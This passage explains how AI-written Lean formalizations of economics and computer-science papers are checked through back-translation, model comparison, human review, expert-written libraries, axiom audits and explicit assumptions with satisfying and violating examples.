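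1. A model that has not seen the paper translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics.
2. Another model compares the translation with the paper's own statement.
3. A separate audit considers the statements together, because the meaning of a term can drift between them.
4. A person can compare the two versions on a dashboard and record a verdict.

The same kind of model writes and judges the Lean code, so, as Garg notes, it may make the same mistake twice. By July 2026, people had reviewed only 10 of the 704 definitions and theorems in the 20 papers. In two of these cases the reviewer was uncertain because the statement used a term such as "convex" from the shared library, and someone would first have to check the library's definition. Garg admits to not knowing whether one of the library's definitions matches the usual meaning. Xiaohui Bei and colleagues have built another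 library, also called EconCSLib, in which an expert writes the main definitions and models help with the proofs. This is slower, but people have checked the definitions that everything else depends on.

Some checks need neither an expert nor a second model. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* applies two such checks to a theorem about games in which everyone does best if all cooperate but cooperating alone is risky. One records which basic axioms each of 56 definitions and theorems depends on. If a later change introduces another axiom or leaves a gap in a proof, the project fails to compile.

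As Li and colleagues pointed out, such a list leaves out a theorem's own hypotheses. This theorem assumes that a player's declared intention is always the real one, which Lean can't establish. The second check therefore states this assumption in one named place, with an example that satisfies it and another that violates it. The example that violates it proves that the assumption rules out some cases.

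Such examples would also have exposed Li's errors. For instance, nobody could have found a system that violates the condition about avoiding catastrophes. An author can write these examples in a few lines, and Lean can check them, whereas Lean can't check a model's verdict on a translation.
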